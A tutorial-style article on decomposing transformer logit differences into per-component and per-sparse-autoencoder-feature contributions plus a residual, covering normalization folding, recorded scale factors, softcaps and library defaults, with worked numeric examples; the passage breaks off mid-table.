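# Writing a transformer's logits as a sum of feature contributions and a residual

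## Logits, the residual stream and features

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in a piece of text and returns a score for every item that could come next. Much of the work on explaining these models starts from one of these scores or the difference between two. For example, researchers might ask why "Mary" scores higher than "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One way to answer is to write the difference as a sum, with a signed term for each recognisable part of the computation and a final term for the remainder. The algebra is elementary, but it requires a score that depends linearly on some vector and a way to split that vector into pieces.

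### Tokens, logits and softmax

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that served for much of the early research, has a list of 50,257. At each position in the text the network computes one number for every token in the list, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

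p_v = exp(logit_v) / Σ_u exp(logit_u)

Now add the same constant k to every logit. Each exponential grows by the factor exp(k), the total grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. The probabilities stay exactly where they were. A single logit therefore means little by itself: a logit of 12 can go with a probability near one or near zero, depending on the rest. The gap between two logits does have a fixed meaning, because it determines the ratio of the two probabilities:

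p_A / p_B = exp(logit_A − logit_B)

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, give an example from GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model assigns a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have". The ratio of these probabilities is 22, and its natural logarithm, about 3.1, is the logit difference they report.

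There are two reasons to explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. The first is practical. If some part of the network adds 5 to every logit in the vocabulary, the prediction doesn't change, but an account of any single logit would still list a contribution of 5. In a difference, the 5 cancels. For a single token, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gets the same cancellation by measuring against the vocabulary average. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) takes the second reason from work on contrastive explanation. A single token's logit mixes several influences, including grammar and meaning. "Has" and "have" share nearly all of these except grammatical number, so the difference between their logits comes close to isolating subject-verb agreement.

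The drawback is that the figure of 3.1 in the Impressionists example describes only the two verb forms, while 97.7% of the probability is on other tokens.

### The residual stream

Inside the network every token starts out as a vector, its embedding. In the largest GPT-2 this is a list of 1,600 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each part reads the current vector, computes an output of the same length and adds that output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After L layers the final hidden state h is

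h = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_L + m_L

where x_0 is the embedding and a_l and m_l are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l.

Each attention layer's output can be split further into contributions from its heads, which run in parallel. The layer is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its final state, ignoring biases, is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

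The sum records what each part wrote on one particular run. The summands are not independent, because later parts compute their outputs from what earlier parts wrote. For example, a different m_2 would usually have led to a different a_5.

What remains is to get from h to the logits. The unembedding matrix holds one row of weights per token, w_v for token v, and the logit is in essence the dot product of h with that row. A final normalization layer intervenes, which among other things divides by a number σ that it computes from h. The next section deals with it properly. For now σ can stay at the value it took on the run in question, as in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), and then

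logit_v = (h · w_v) / σ

The output direction q is the row w_A for the logit of a single token A, and w_A − w_B for the difference between the logits of tokens A and B. In both cases, the score to explain is s = (h · q) / σ.

### One number per summand

The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of its dot products with each term, so a logit difference can be split into contributions. A toy model with two-dimensional vectors illustrates this. Let the embedding be (1, 0), the attention output (2, 1) and the MLP output (−1, 1), so that h = (2, 2). Let w_A = (3, 1), w_B = (1, 0) and σ = 2. The logits of A and B are 4 and 1, and their difference of 3 makes A about twenty times as probable as B. The output direction is q = w_A − w_B = (2, 1). Taking each summand's dot product with q and dividing by σ gives 1 for the embedding, 2.5 for attention and −0.5 for the MLP, which add up to 3. Attention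 contributes most of the difference in favour of A, and the MLP slightly reduces it.

This procedure is called direct logit attribution because it counts only the direct route from a head's output to the logits, through the addition at the end. The head's output also feeds every later layer, and those layers' outputs reach the logits in turn. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) separates the two routes in a single line of algebra.

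The argument does not require the score to be a logit. *reward-lens* (2026) applies the same split to reward models, networks that output a single number rating a response, by replacing q with the reward model's one output vector.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by multiplying vectors from GPT-2's intermediate layers by the unembedding matrix as though they were final. The early layers often gave nonsense, the middle ones plausible guesses, and the later ones refinements of those guesses. After "model with 175", an intermediate layer ranked "million" highest, while the last layers ranked a comma highest. Nostalgebraist described the method as partial, since the vectors may hold information that does not show up in the token scores.

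The logit lens decodes the residual stream, which is a running total of the layers' outputs. Elhage and colleagues analyzed the individual terms of this sum, which they considered more fundamental than the total, and computed the "logit effect" of individual heads. They studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and left layer normalization out of their equations.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to a small but real language model, GPT-2 small. They studied how it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they call indirect object identification. Their main measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The right name's average probability was only 49%, so here too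 the difference leaves out much of the prediction. They located the important heads mainly by swapping in activations from other prompts, and used dot products with the names' unembedding rows to check what those heads wrote. Some heads copied the name they attended to into the output. Others reliably wrote in the direction opposite to that name's unembedding row, which is why the signs of contributions matter. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the dot products were not properly scaled, because of the normalization layer.

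More recent work accounts for the logits more exactly. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models of three to four billion parameters that had to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. On each prompt, the contributions of all heads and MLPs summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's own logit (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit used for logits). No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so 1.3 nats for an answer had to come from at least seven heads.

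### Why heads and neurons are coarse units

A list of head contributions shows which heads wrote something in favour of the answer, but not what they wrote. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. If such a head adds 0.2 to the logit of "she", the share due to gender cannot be determined from that number. A layer's contribution is even less specific, since each layer combines many heads or thousands of neurons. Wang and colleagues call their own component-level description "more coarse-grained" than one whose units are meaningful directions.

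Direct logit attribution also works for single neurons, because an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, each contributing a fixed vector times its current activation. But most neurons in modern transformers are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a range of apparently unrelated things, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports, although neurons with a single meaning can occur in the same layer. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can use far more features than it has dimensions, so it assigns them directions that are not at right angles, which causes some interference. The interference does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses this argument mathematically for a toy network. Superposition is probably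 not the only cause. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that a neuron also responds to several features if their directions are rotated relative to the neurons, even when there are enough dimensions for all the features. On either account, the meaningful units are directions that span several neurons, and these directions have to be found before logits can be attributed to them.

The weights on the output side have the same problem. "Bug" has one unembedding row, which must serve for insects and for software alike.

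### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that looks for such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version. Given a vector x, an encoder computes a coefficient for each entry of a large dictionary:

z_i = ReLU(u_i · x + β_i)

Here u_i and β_i are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the dictionary's directions d_i and a constant offset b:

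x̂ = b + Σ z_i d_i

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. The penalty multiplies each z_i by the length of d_i. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening the directions to match, without setting any more coefficients to zero. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

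A direction d_i together with its coefficient z_i is what this literature calls a feature. The reconstruction is never perfect, so there is also a reconstruction error e, the vector left over:

x = b + Σ z_i d_i + e

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about one, four and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many had a recognisable subject; one responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in images. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the vectors, so up to 35% of it could end up in e. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active over ten million tokens. The team cautioned that it had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

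*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to an older test case, the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, and looks for sparse features associated with the model's mistakes.

### The identity

Everything is now in place for the sum. The score is a dot product of two vectors, the hidden state and the output direction, and a sparse dictionary can break up either one. Later sections take the two options in turn. Both lead to an equation of the same form:

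s = c_0 + Σ c_i + r

The score is the sum of a base term, one signed contribution for each feature, and a residual term, each a single number in logits. The base term c_0 comes from biases and the dictionary's offset, so it belongs to no feature. A positive c_i means that feature i raised the score. If the score is a logit difference, this means the feature raised A's logit relative to B's. The residual term r is the contribution of the reconstruction error.

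He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example from Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, in *Sparse Readout Prism*. After the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the model scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". This difference is the sum of +20.43 from the features, −0.06 from the residual term and zero from the base term. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects, a distinction that the single row for "bug" could not show.

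The equation holds exactly for any dictionary, because r is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. Even a dictionary of random directions would satisfy it, though very likely with a far larger r. Whether a given sum explains anything depends on how large r is and on what the features mean.

The word "residual" has two meanings here. The residual stream is a vector, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and it contains all the information the final logits depend on. The residual term r is a single number, the part of one score that the features do not account for.

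## Preparing the output layers so that the sum is exact

The expression (h · w_v) / σ leaves out most of what a model does between its final hidden state and its logits. The model also subtracts the state's mean, scales each coordinate separately, and adds constants, and some models squash the result at the end. An attribution that skips these steps gives plausible numbers, but they do not add up to the model's logit. Nearly all of the steps are linear, so a researcher can fold them into the output weights before splitting the logit into contributions. The division by σ cannot be folded in and needs separate treatment.

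### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 normalizes with LayerNorm. For a hidden state h with n coordinates, it computes

σ = √( (1/n) Σ_j (h_j − mean(h))² + ε )

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ + β

The subtraction applies to every coordinate, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors learned in training. They are the same for every text, whereas σ is computed from h and so differs from token to token.

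Many newer models, including Qwen and Gemma, use a simpler layer called RMSNorm:

σ = √( (1/n) Σ_j h_j² + ε )

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / σ

RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and usually has no β. Its denominator can differ a lot from LayerNorm's. For h = (5, 5, 1, 1), the mean is 3, and the denominator σ is 2 under LayerNorm but about 3.61 under RMSNorm.

The unembedding gives token v the logit w_v · LayerNorm(h) + b_v, where b_v is a bias that many models leave out.

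### Folding the gain, the bias and the mean into the rows

Let P stand for subtracting the mean, so that Ph is h with its mean removed. With LayerNorm written out, the logit is

logit_v = w_v · (γ ⊙ Ph / σ + β) + b_v

The gain multiplies each coordinate of the state, and the dot product then multiplies the same coordinate by a weight. The order of the two multiplications doesn't matter, so γ can move from the state to the row:

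logit_v = (γ ⊙ w_v) · Ph / σ + w_v · β + b_v

The subtraction of the mean can move as well. For any vector u, both u · Ph and Pu · h equal u · h − n·mean(u)·mean(h), so it makes no difference which of the two vectors loses its mean. That gives the prepared form:

logit_v = [P(γ ⊙ w_v)] · h / σ + (w_v · β + b_v)

The vector in square brackets is the prepared unembedding row. The last bracket is a constant for each token and goes into the base term c_0. For RMSNorm, P drops out, and β usually does too. *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) used this simpler version to split the logits of gemma-2b, a small Google model, into contributions from its layers.

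Apart from rounding, the prepared weights give the same logits as the original weights on every input. The gain γ has to be folded into the weights before the mean is subtracted, because multiplying a vector by γ generally changes its mean.

A small example shows the error that folding prevents. Let h = (5, 5, 1, 1) again, with γ = (2, 1, 1, 1), β = (0, 0, 1, 0), w_A = (1, 2, 0, 0), w_B = (0, 1, 2, 1) and no b_v. LayerNorm turns h into (2, 1, 0, −1), so the logits of A and B are 4 and 0. The prepared rows are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1, 0), and their difference is the output direction q = (2, 1, −2, −1). Then q · h / σ = 12/2 = 6 and the base term is (w_A − w_B) · β = −2, so the total is 4, which matches the difference between the logits. With the raw rows and no base term, (w_A − w_B) · h / σ = 3.5. The gap of 0.5 could be mistaken for rounding error, but it comes from leaving out the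 gain, the mean subtraction and the bias, whose effects nearly cancel here.

The base term can remain in a logit difference. It was zero for "bug" and "insect" in the example, but in a model with a β the difference includes (w_A − w_B) · β, which belongs to no layer or feature.

Removing the mean from h deletes its component along the vector of all ones, as explained in *further comments*, the notes on weight processing that accompany the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens. LayerNorm does this every time a layer reads from the residual stream, so a LayerNorm model in effect works with one dimension fewer than it has. One can therefore also subtract the mean from everything that writes to the stream, namely the embeddings and the output matrices and biases of the attention and MLP layers. This changes h but leaves the logits the same.

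The same step would change the output of an RMSNorm model, because that output depends on the mean. Subtracting the mean from (5, 5, 1, 1) leaves (2, 2, −2, −2) and lowers the RMSNorm denominator from 3.61 to 2. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, an annotated listing of the library's older model loader, says both mean removal and bias folding should be off when the function folds RMSNorm.

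Some models, such as GPT-2, use a single matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. Folding γ into that matrix would also change the token embeddings fed into the network. The current TransformerLens loader therefore copies the unembedding before it changes anything.

### Centring the unembedding rows

The operation P averages over the coordinates of a single row. "Centring the unembedding" instead averages each coordinate over all the tokens and subtracts the resulting mean row from every row, which lowers every logit at a given position by the same amount.

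Centring therefore changes the logits, whereas folding does not. If A and B were the whole vocabulary in the example above, centring the rows and the per-token constants would turn the logits 4 and 0 into 2 and −2, leaving their difference of 4 and the probabilities unchanged. Centring is unnecessary when the score is a logit difference, because the mean row cancels in w_A − w_B. When the score is a single token's logit, centring makes the contributions explain how far that logit lies above the vocabulary average, rather than the logit itself. Chen and colleagues also chose this average as their baseline.

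"Vocabulary" can be slightly ambiguous because the unembedding matrix and the tokenizer's list of tokens can differ in size, as He and colleagues found on Qwen3.5-9B. An average over all the matrix's rows is then not quite an average over the listed tokens. This affects a single token's centred logit but not the difference between two tokens' logits.

### Recording σ and holding it fixed

The remaining step, division by σ, is not linear, so we cannot fold it into the weights. Doubling h also doubles σ, which leaves the normalized vector unchanged if we ignore ε, whereas a linear map would double its output.

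The way around this is to run the model on the text in question, record the σ it computed at the relevant position, and treat it as an ordinary number from then on. For this one input, nothing about the model's calculation has changed, since the recorded σ is the number by which the model divided. The score is then linear in h, and if h is a sum of parts x_k, it splits exactly:

s = c_0 + Σ_k (q · x_k) / σ

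In the example, let the embedding be (1, 1, 2, 0), the attention output (0, 4, 0, 0) and the MLP output (4, 0, −1, 1). These add up to h. Their contributions to the logit difference are −0.5, 2 and 4.5. Adding the base term of −2 gives 4, which is the model's logit difference.

It is tempting to normalize each part by itself, as though it were a small hidden state. The parts have denominators of their own, about 0.71, 1.73 and 1.87, and these sum to 4.31, more than twice the σ of the whole. Dividing each part by its own denominator gives contributions of −1.41, 2.31 and 4.81. They sum to 5.71 where the correct figure is 6, and the embedding's contribution has nearly tripled. The squares do not add up either. Leaving ε aside, σ² is the variance of the coordinates of h, and the variance of a sum includes a term for every pair of summands:

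σ² = Σ_k var(x_k) + 2 Σ_{k<l} cov(x_k, x_l)

The variances of the parts in the example are 0.5, 3 and 3.5, which add up to 7. The covariance terms subtract 3, leaving σ² = 4. This reduction occurs because the parts partly cancel one another, and there is no natural rule for dividing it among them. So all contributions share a single factor σ.

The function for direct logit attribution in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) follows this procedure. It subtracts the mean from each part if the model uses LayerNorm, divides all parts by the same recorded scale, and takes dot products with the unembedding rows. The same file has a mode that recomputes the normalization for each vector separately, intended only for the logit lens and its running totals. Using this mode on the individual terms of the sum would produce the error just described.

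A wrong σ by itself is a fairly mild error. It multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so it preserves the signs and proportions within one prompt and distorts only the total and comparisons between prompts. A missing γ is worse because it distorts each contribution differently.

With σ fixed at its recorded value, the linear formula reproduces the model only on this input and any others that happen to have the same σ. *further comments* calls the division "by far the most irritating part of LayerNorm" but says that one can mostly treat the factor as a constant, since it applies to the whole stream. The exception is a circuit that makes up a good fraction of the stream's length, because removing it changes σ noticeably. This problem comes up again in the discussion of removing features, as do models that researchers have fine-tuned to work without normalization.

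### Where the constants inside the network go

The layers also have biases, which are already part of h. In many models each attention head has a value bias, a constant that the head adds to whatever it copies from earlier positions. The head takes a weighted average over those positions with weights that sum to one, so the constant is unchanged wherever the head attends. Crediting it to the head would therefore add no information about the head's behaviour on this text. TransformerLens moves a layer's value biases into one output bias, and its full decomposition of the stream lists all accumulated layer biases as a separate item. This changes how the total is divided between the heads and the base term, but not the total itself.

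These inner biases pass through the final normalization, unlike w_v · β. Their contribution to each logit is a fixed dot product divided by σ, so it varies from one text to the next as σ does.

Gemma models multiply the embedding by the square root of the vector length before the first layer, according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*, so the first term of the sum has to be the scaled vector. For gemma-2b, with vectors of length 2,048, the raw row from the table would be about 45 times too small. This error would matter a great deal, because Nguyễn found a strongly positive contribution from the embedding in this model, followed by an equally strong negative one from the first attention layer. His explanation is that gemma-2b uses the same vectors for input and output, so the input token's embedding has a large dot product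 with its own unembedding row and favours repeating the token. The next layer then has to cancel this.

### Softcaps

Some models apply one more function after the unembedding. In Gemma-4, Google's 2026 family of open models, each raw logit x becomes

30 · tanh(x / 30)

which keeps it between −30 and 30. The function hardly changes small logits and compresses large ones. Raw logits of 20 and 17 become 17.48 and 15.39, so a gap of 3 shrinks to 2.10. In terms of probability, A is about 8 times as likely as B, while the raw gap would suggest 20 times. Raw logits of 5 and 2 also have a gap of 3, and there the cap leaves 2.96 of it.

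A softcap breaks the identity for the final logits, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. The usual solution is to explain the raw logits, for which the sum is still exact. Because tanh is an increasing function, the cap doesn't change the ranking of the tokens or the sign of any difference between logits. Multiplying every term by the ratio of the capped gap to the raw gap, here 2.10/3, would make the terms add up to the capped gap. But this ratio depends on the values of both logits, so contributions from different prompts or token pairs would no longer be on the same scale. He and colleagues left the two Gemma-4 models out of their comparison with simpler methods, which covers only the six models whose scores are linear in the state. When they tested Gemma's predicted probabilities, they applied the cap first.

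Centring the unembedding rows also changes the probabilities when a model has a softcap. Suppose the average logit over the vocabulary is 10. Centring turns raw logits of 20 and 17 into 10 and 7, which the cap then turns into 9.65 and 6.88. The gap between them is 2.77, compared with 2.10 in the original model. Both TransformerLens loaders therefore turn this centring off, with a warning, for any model with a softcap. Centring would still be safe for attributing the raw logits, as long as nobody applies the cap to the centred logits.

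### Normalization in unusual places

In most current models each layer normalizes its input, and its output goes into the stream as it is. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead normalizes the output of each layer before adding it. The final state is still a plain sum, but the summands are now the normalized outputs:

h = x_0 + N(a_1) + N(m_1) + … + N(a_L) + N(m_L)

Recording a_1 instead of N(a_1) gives a sum that differs from h, sometimes by a lot. Splitting an attention output into heads also takes an extra step, because all the heads of a layer now share an inner gain and an inner denominator, and this denominator must also come from the recorded run. The original transformer and BERT normalize the running total after each addition. Every later normalization then rescales all earlier contributions, so the simple sum for h no longer holds unless it includes all those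 factors.

For OLMo 2, the older loader in TransformerLens turns off both folding and the removal of the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. It also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, whose MLPs consist of several alternative networks. This precaution covers the entire network, including the final layer, where folding would be possible. The attribution function multiplies by the unfolded unembedding rows, so for these models it leaves out the gain γ, and the researcher has to include it by hand.

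### Rescaled activations and rounding

A sparse autoencoder is often trained on vectors scaled by a constant k so that their typical length suits the training settings. Its offset, feature terms and error then add up to k·h instead of the original vector h, so each must be divided by k before it enters the sum. Otherwise every contribution is off by a factor of k. Computing the residual by subtraction hides this mistake, because the residual then absorbs the discrepancy. He and colleagues have a similar problem with unembedding rows. They subtract the mean row from each row, divide the result by its length, train on these normalized rows, and then multiply the learned coefficients by the same length.

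Rounding limits how exact the sum can be. Many models store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32 its values are 0.125 apart, so storing a logit near 20 can introduce an error of 0.06, as large as the residual term of −0.06 in the example with "bug" and "insect". A term of this size is informative about the dictionary only if the calculation ran in higher precision, such as the 32-bit format float32, whose values near 20 are about two millionths apart. Large contributions of opposite sign, such as those from the embedding and the first attention layer in gemma-2b, make the problem worse because they bring in rounding errors in proportion to their own size, even if they nearly cancel.

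The prepared weights are also rounded, because each entry of γ ⊙ w_v is a new number that has to fit the number format. TransformerLens converts the weights to float32 before processing them, and its older loader recommends loading unprocessed weights when a user asks for lower precision. The compression code of vLLM, a library for running language models efficiently, fuses the normalization gain into the next linear layer in the same way. When it removes the mean from the embeddings, it calculates in a set precision and then converts the result back to the model's original format. After such a conversion, the algebra holds only up to that format's rounding error.

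Even in float32, two runs of the same model can give different results. TransformerLens reports that two common implementations of attention differ by about 0.001 because they carry out the same operations in a different order. The logits used to check the sum should therefore come from the same run as the terms being summed.

### What the libraries do by default

By default, the older loader in TransformerLens folded the normalization, removed the mean from the writing weights, centred the unembedding and moved the value biases. According to the library's migration guide, the version 3 loader instead keeps the weights exactly as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, distributes them, and users who want the old behaviour have to call `enable_compatibility_mode`.

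Code written for the old version can therefore run under the new one without an error and return different attributions. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* calls the results of direct logit attribution with raw weights "wrong". It also warns that the function alters the weights in place, that it should not be called twice, and that only reloading the model restores the raw weights. One entry misleadingly attributes the mismatch between the processed logits and Hugging Face's to folding. The mismatch comes from centring the unembedding, and the document's own table describes folding as mathematically equivalent.

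Even with processed weights, the attribution function in TransformerLens returns only the dot products and does not add the unembedding bias. After folding, that bias contains w_v · β, including in a model like GPT-2 that had no unembedding bias before. The contributions therefore sum to the logit minus the base term. For a logit difference, the missing amount is (w_A − w_B) · β.

Combining tools can instead apply the gain twice. Tuned Lens, a library for training decoders that turn intermediate states into token predictions, applies the final normalization itself, so its tutorial on using the two libraries together loads GPT-2 with folding switched off.

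### Checking the sum

A useful check computes each term independently, including r, and then compares the total with the model's logit. If r is obtained by subtraction, the total matches automatically, so the match doesn't show that the other terms are correct.

1. Load the model in float32 and run the prompt once. Record the parts, the final hidden state h, the denominator σ, the vector that enters the unembedding and the logits. In TransformerLens the last two are available as unembed.hook_in and unembed.hook_out, which TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists, and σ as ln_final.hook_scale.

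2. Multiply the vector that enters the unembedding by the original rows and add b_v. The result should equal the model's logits, or its raw logits if there is a softcap; in that case, apply the cap and compare again. He and colleagues made this check on Qwen3.5-9B and reproduced the logits to bfloat16 precision.

3. Compute q · h / σ + c_0 from the prepared rows and compare it with the logit difference. This tests the preparation before any splitting takes place. If the two disagree by (w_A − w_B) · β, the base term is missing. If a single logit is wrong but the differences are right, the rows are centred and the reference logits are not, or the other way round.

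4. Add up the parts as vectors and compare the total with h itself. A dot product with q can conceal an error that happens to be at right angles to q, and the same error will show up with the next pair of tokens.

5. Once a dictionary supplies the features, compute the residual term from the reconstruction error, as a dot product of its own. For a split of the hidden state this is r = (q · e) / σ, where e is h minus the dictionary's reconstruction in the original units. Then add c_0, the contributions and r, and compare the sum with s.

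6. Repeat this on several prompts and token pairs, and report the largest mismatch next to the typical size of r. If the two are of similar size, r reflects arithmetic as much as it reflects the dictionary.

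## Splitting the hidden state into features

Once the output weights are prepared and σ is recorded, any way of writing h as a sum also splits the score into a sum. A sparse autoencoder gives a sum over features instead of layers and heads.

Suppose the autoencoder works on the final residual stream, the vector h that enters the last normalization layer. For each text it gives

h = b + Σ z_i d_i + e

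where b is the dictionary's offset, z_i the coefficient of feature i, d_i its direction and e the reconstruction error. Taking the dot product with the prepared output direction q and dividing by σ gives

s = [q · b + Σ z_i (q · d_i) + q · e] / σ + c_bias

Here c_bias is the constant left over from preparing the weights, which for a logit difference is (w_A − w_B) · β + b_A − b_B. The terms of the identity are then

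c_0 = (q · b) / σ + c_bias

c_i = z_i (q · d_i) / σ

r = (q · e) / σ

The coefficient z_i measures how strongly the feature is present in this text, and q · d_i measures how much one unit of the feature favours A over B. A ReLU encoder never produces a negative z_i, and σ is always positive, so the sign of a contribution comes from q · d_i alone. For a given pair of tokens, q · d_i depends only on the weights, so a feature that counts against A on one text does so on every text where it is active.

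### A worked example

This example uses a model with RMSNorm, two-dimensional states and no biases in its output layers. Let h = (7, 1), so σ = √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. Let q = (1, −2). The dictionary has the offset b = (1, 0) and two active features, d_1 = (1, 0) with coefficient 4 and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) with coefficient 2.5. The error is e = (0.5, −1).

| Part of h | Vector | Dot product with q | Divided by σ |
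|---|---|---|---|
| Offset b | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Feature 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Feature 2 | (1.5, 2) | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Error e | (0.5, −1) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole state h | (7, 1) | 5 | 1.0 |

Feature 2 has a positive coefficient and a negative contribution. To see why, suppose the prepared rows are w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0, 2), whose difference is q. Feature 2 then adds 0.3 to the logit of A and 0.8 to the logit of B. It raises both, but it raises B more, and so lowers the difference by 0.5. (Removing the feature would not simply raise the score by 0.5, because σ would change too.)

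The offset and the features together contribute 0.5, half of the score. The error is less than a sixth as long as h, but it happens to point exactly along q, so it affects the score as much as an error of that length can.

Another dictionary could divide the score differently even with the error unchanged. For example, adding a third direction, (0.6, −0.8), and setting the coefficients of the three features to 0, 5.83 and 3.33 gives the same reconstruction as before. The contributions are now 0, −1.17 and +1.47, which still add up to 0.3, but feature 1 no longer contributes and feature 2 counts against A more than twice as heavily as before.

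A proposition in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this precise for activations that all lie along a single line, x = a·v. Infinitely many autoencoders that keep only the k largest coefficients, with k at least two, rebuild such activations with zero error. The construction replaces v with two directions, cos θ · v + sin θ · u and cos θ · v − sin θ · u, where u is perpendicular to v. When the two coefficients are equal, the u components cancel. As θ approaches a right angle, the coefficients have to grow, and unless q is perpendicular to u, the two contributions become arbitrarily large with opposite signs while their sum stays the same. A penalty on the size of the coefficients would favour the single direction v, but a limit on their number does not. Real hidden states vary in many directions, which constrains a dictionary more than a single line does. Still,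 a small residual term does not by itself show that the individual contributions are correct. He et al. acknowledge the same limitation for dictionaries of output weights.

### Choosing the base term

The offset b is the usual starting point for the sum because the autoencoder comes with one. Nothing in the algebra requires it. Pick any reference state h⁰ and write it over the same dictionary, with coefficients z_i⁰ and error e⁰. Subtracting it from h gives

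s = (q · h⁰)/σ + Σ (z_i − z_i⁰)(q · d_i)/σ + q · (e − e⁰)/σ + c_bias

A contribution now measures how far a feature differs from its level in the reference state. If h⁰ = b and the reference state's coefficients and error are all zero, the formula reduces to the original one.

The average hidden state over a dataset is another natural reference. Averaging is linear, so the average state equals b, plus the sum over features of each average coefficient times its direction, plus the average error. We have to average the recorded coefficients rather than run the encoder on the average state, which would give different numbers because of the ReLU.

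The table applies four choices to the example. For the dataset mean, the assumed average coefficients are 3 and 1, and the assumed average error is zero. The second input has the state (2, 2), with dictionary coefficients 0 and 2.5 and error (−0.5, 0).

| Reference state | Base term | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Residual term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Offset b | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
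| Dataset mean | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Second input | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With zero as the reference, the sum must also include the offset's 0.2. Here it is included in the residual term, but it could equally be listed as a feature that is always on. The larger changes are in the other two rows. Feature 1 contributes the most to the score relative to the offset, but only a little relative to an average text, because it is nearly as strong in that text.

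A practical drawback of using a dataset mean as the reference is that the sum has far more terms. A feature that is absent from the text contributes nothing when the reference is b, but it contributes −z_i⁰(q · d_i)/σ when the reference is the mean. Every feature that is ever active on the dataset then has a term, so a sum of perhaps a few hundred contributions grows to thousands or millions, most of them tiny.

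Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, avoided this problem by building a very small dictionary by hand. They used the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small and described each prompt by the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order of the two. The feature for a value such as "the subject is John" is the average activation over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts, so it has meaning only relative to the average prompt in the task. An activation is then roughly the dataset mean plus the prompt's three features.

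The reference also affects measures of how much a feature matters to the state itself. Makelov and colleagues weight each feature by the dot product of its vector, z_i d_i, with the reconstruction minus the offset, scaled so that the weights sum to one. In the two-dimensional example, features 1 and 2 get 64% and 36%. Including the offset would give them 56% and 30%, with 14% for the offset. None of these shares measures a feature's effect on the score, since feature 2 makes up a good part of the state but lowers the score.

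### Explaining the difference between two inputs

Often the interesting question is why the model prefers A on one text and B on another. Let the second text have the state h′, the denominator σ′ and the score s′, with the same output direction. Subtracting the two identities gives

s − s′ = (1/σ − 1/σ′)(q · b) + Σ (z_i/σ − z_i′/σ′)(q · d_i) + q · (e/σ − e′/σ′)

The constant c_bias cancels. The offset cancels only if the denominators are equal, although the dictionary is the same for both texts. Each coefficient has to be divided by the denominator of its own text before the subtraction. For the second input above, σ′ = 2 and the score is −1:

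| Term | First text | Second text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base term | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Feature 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
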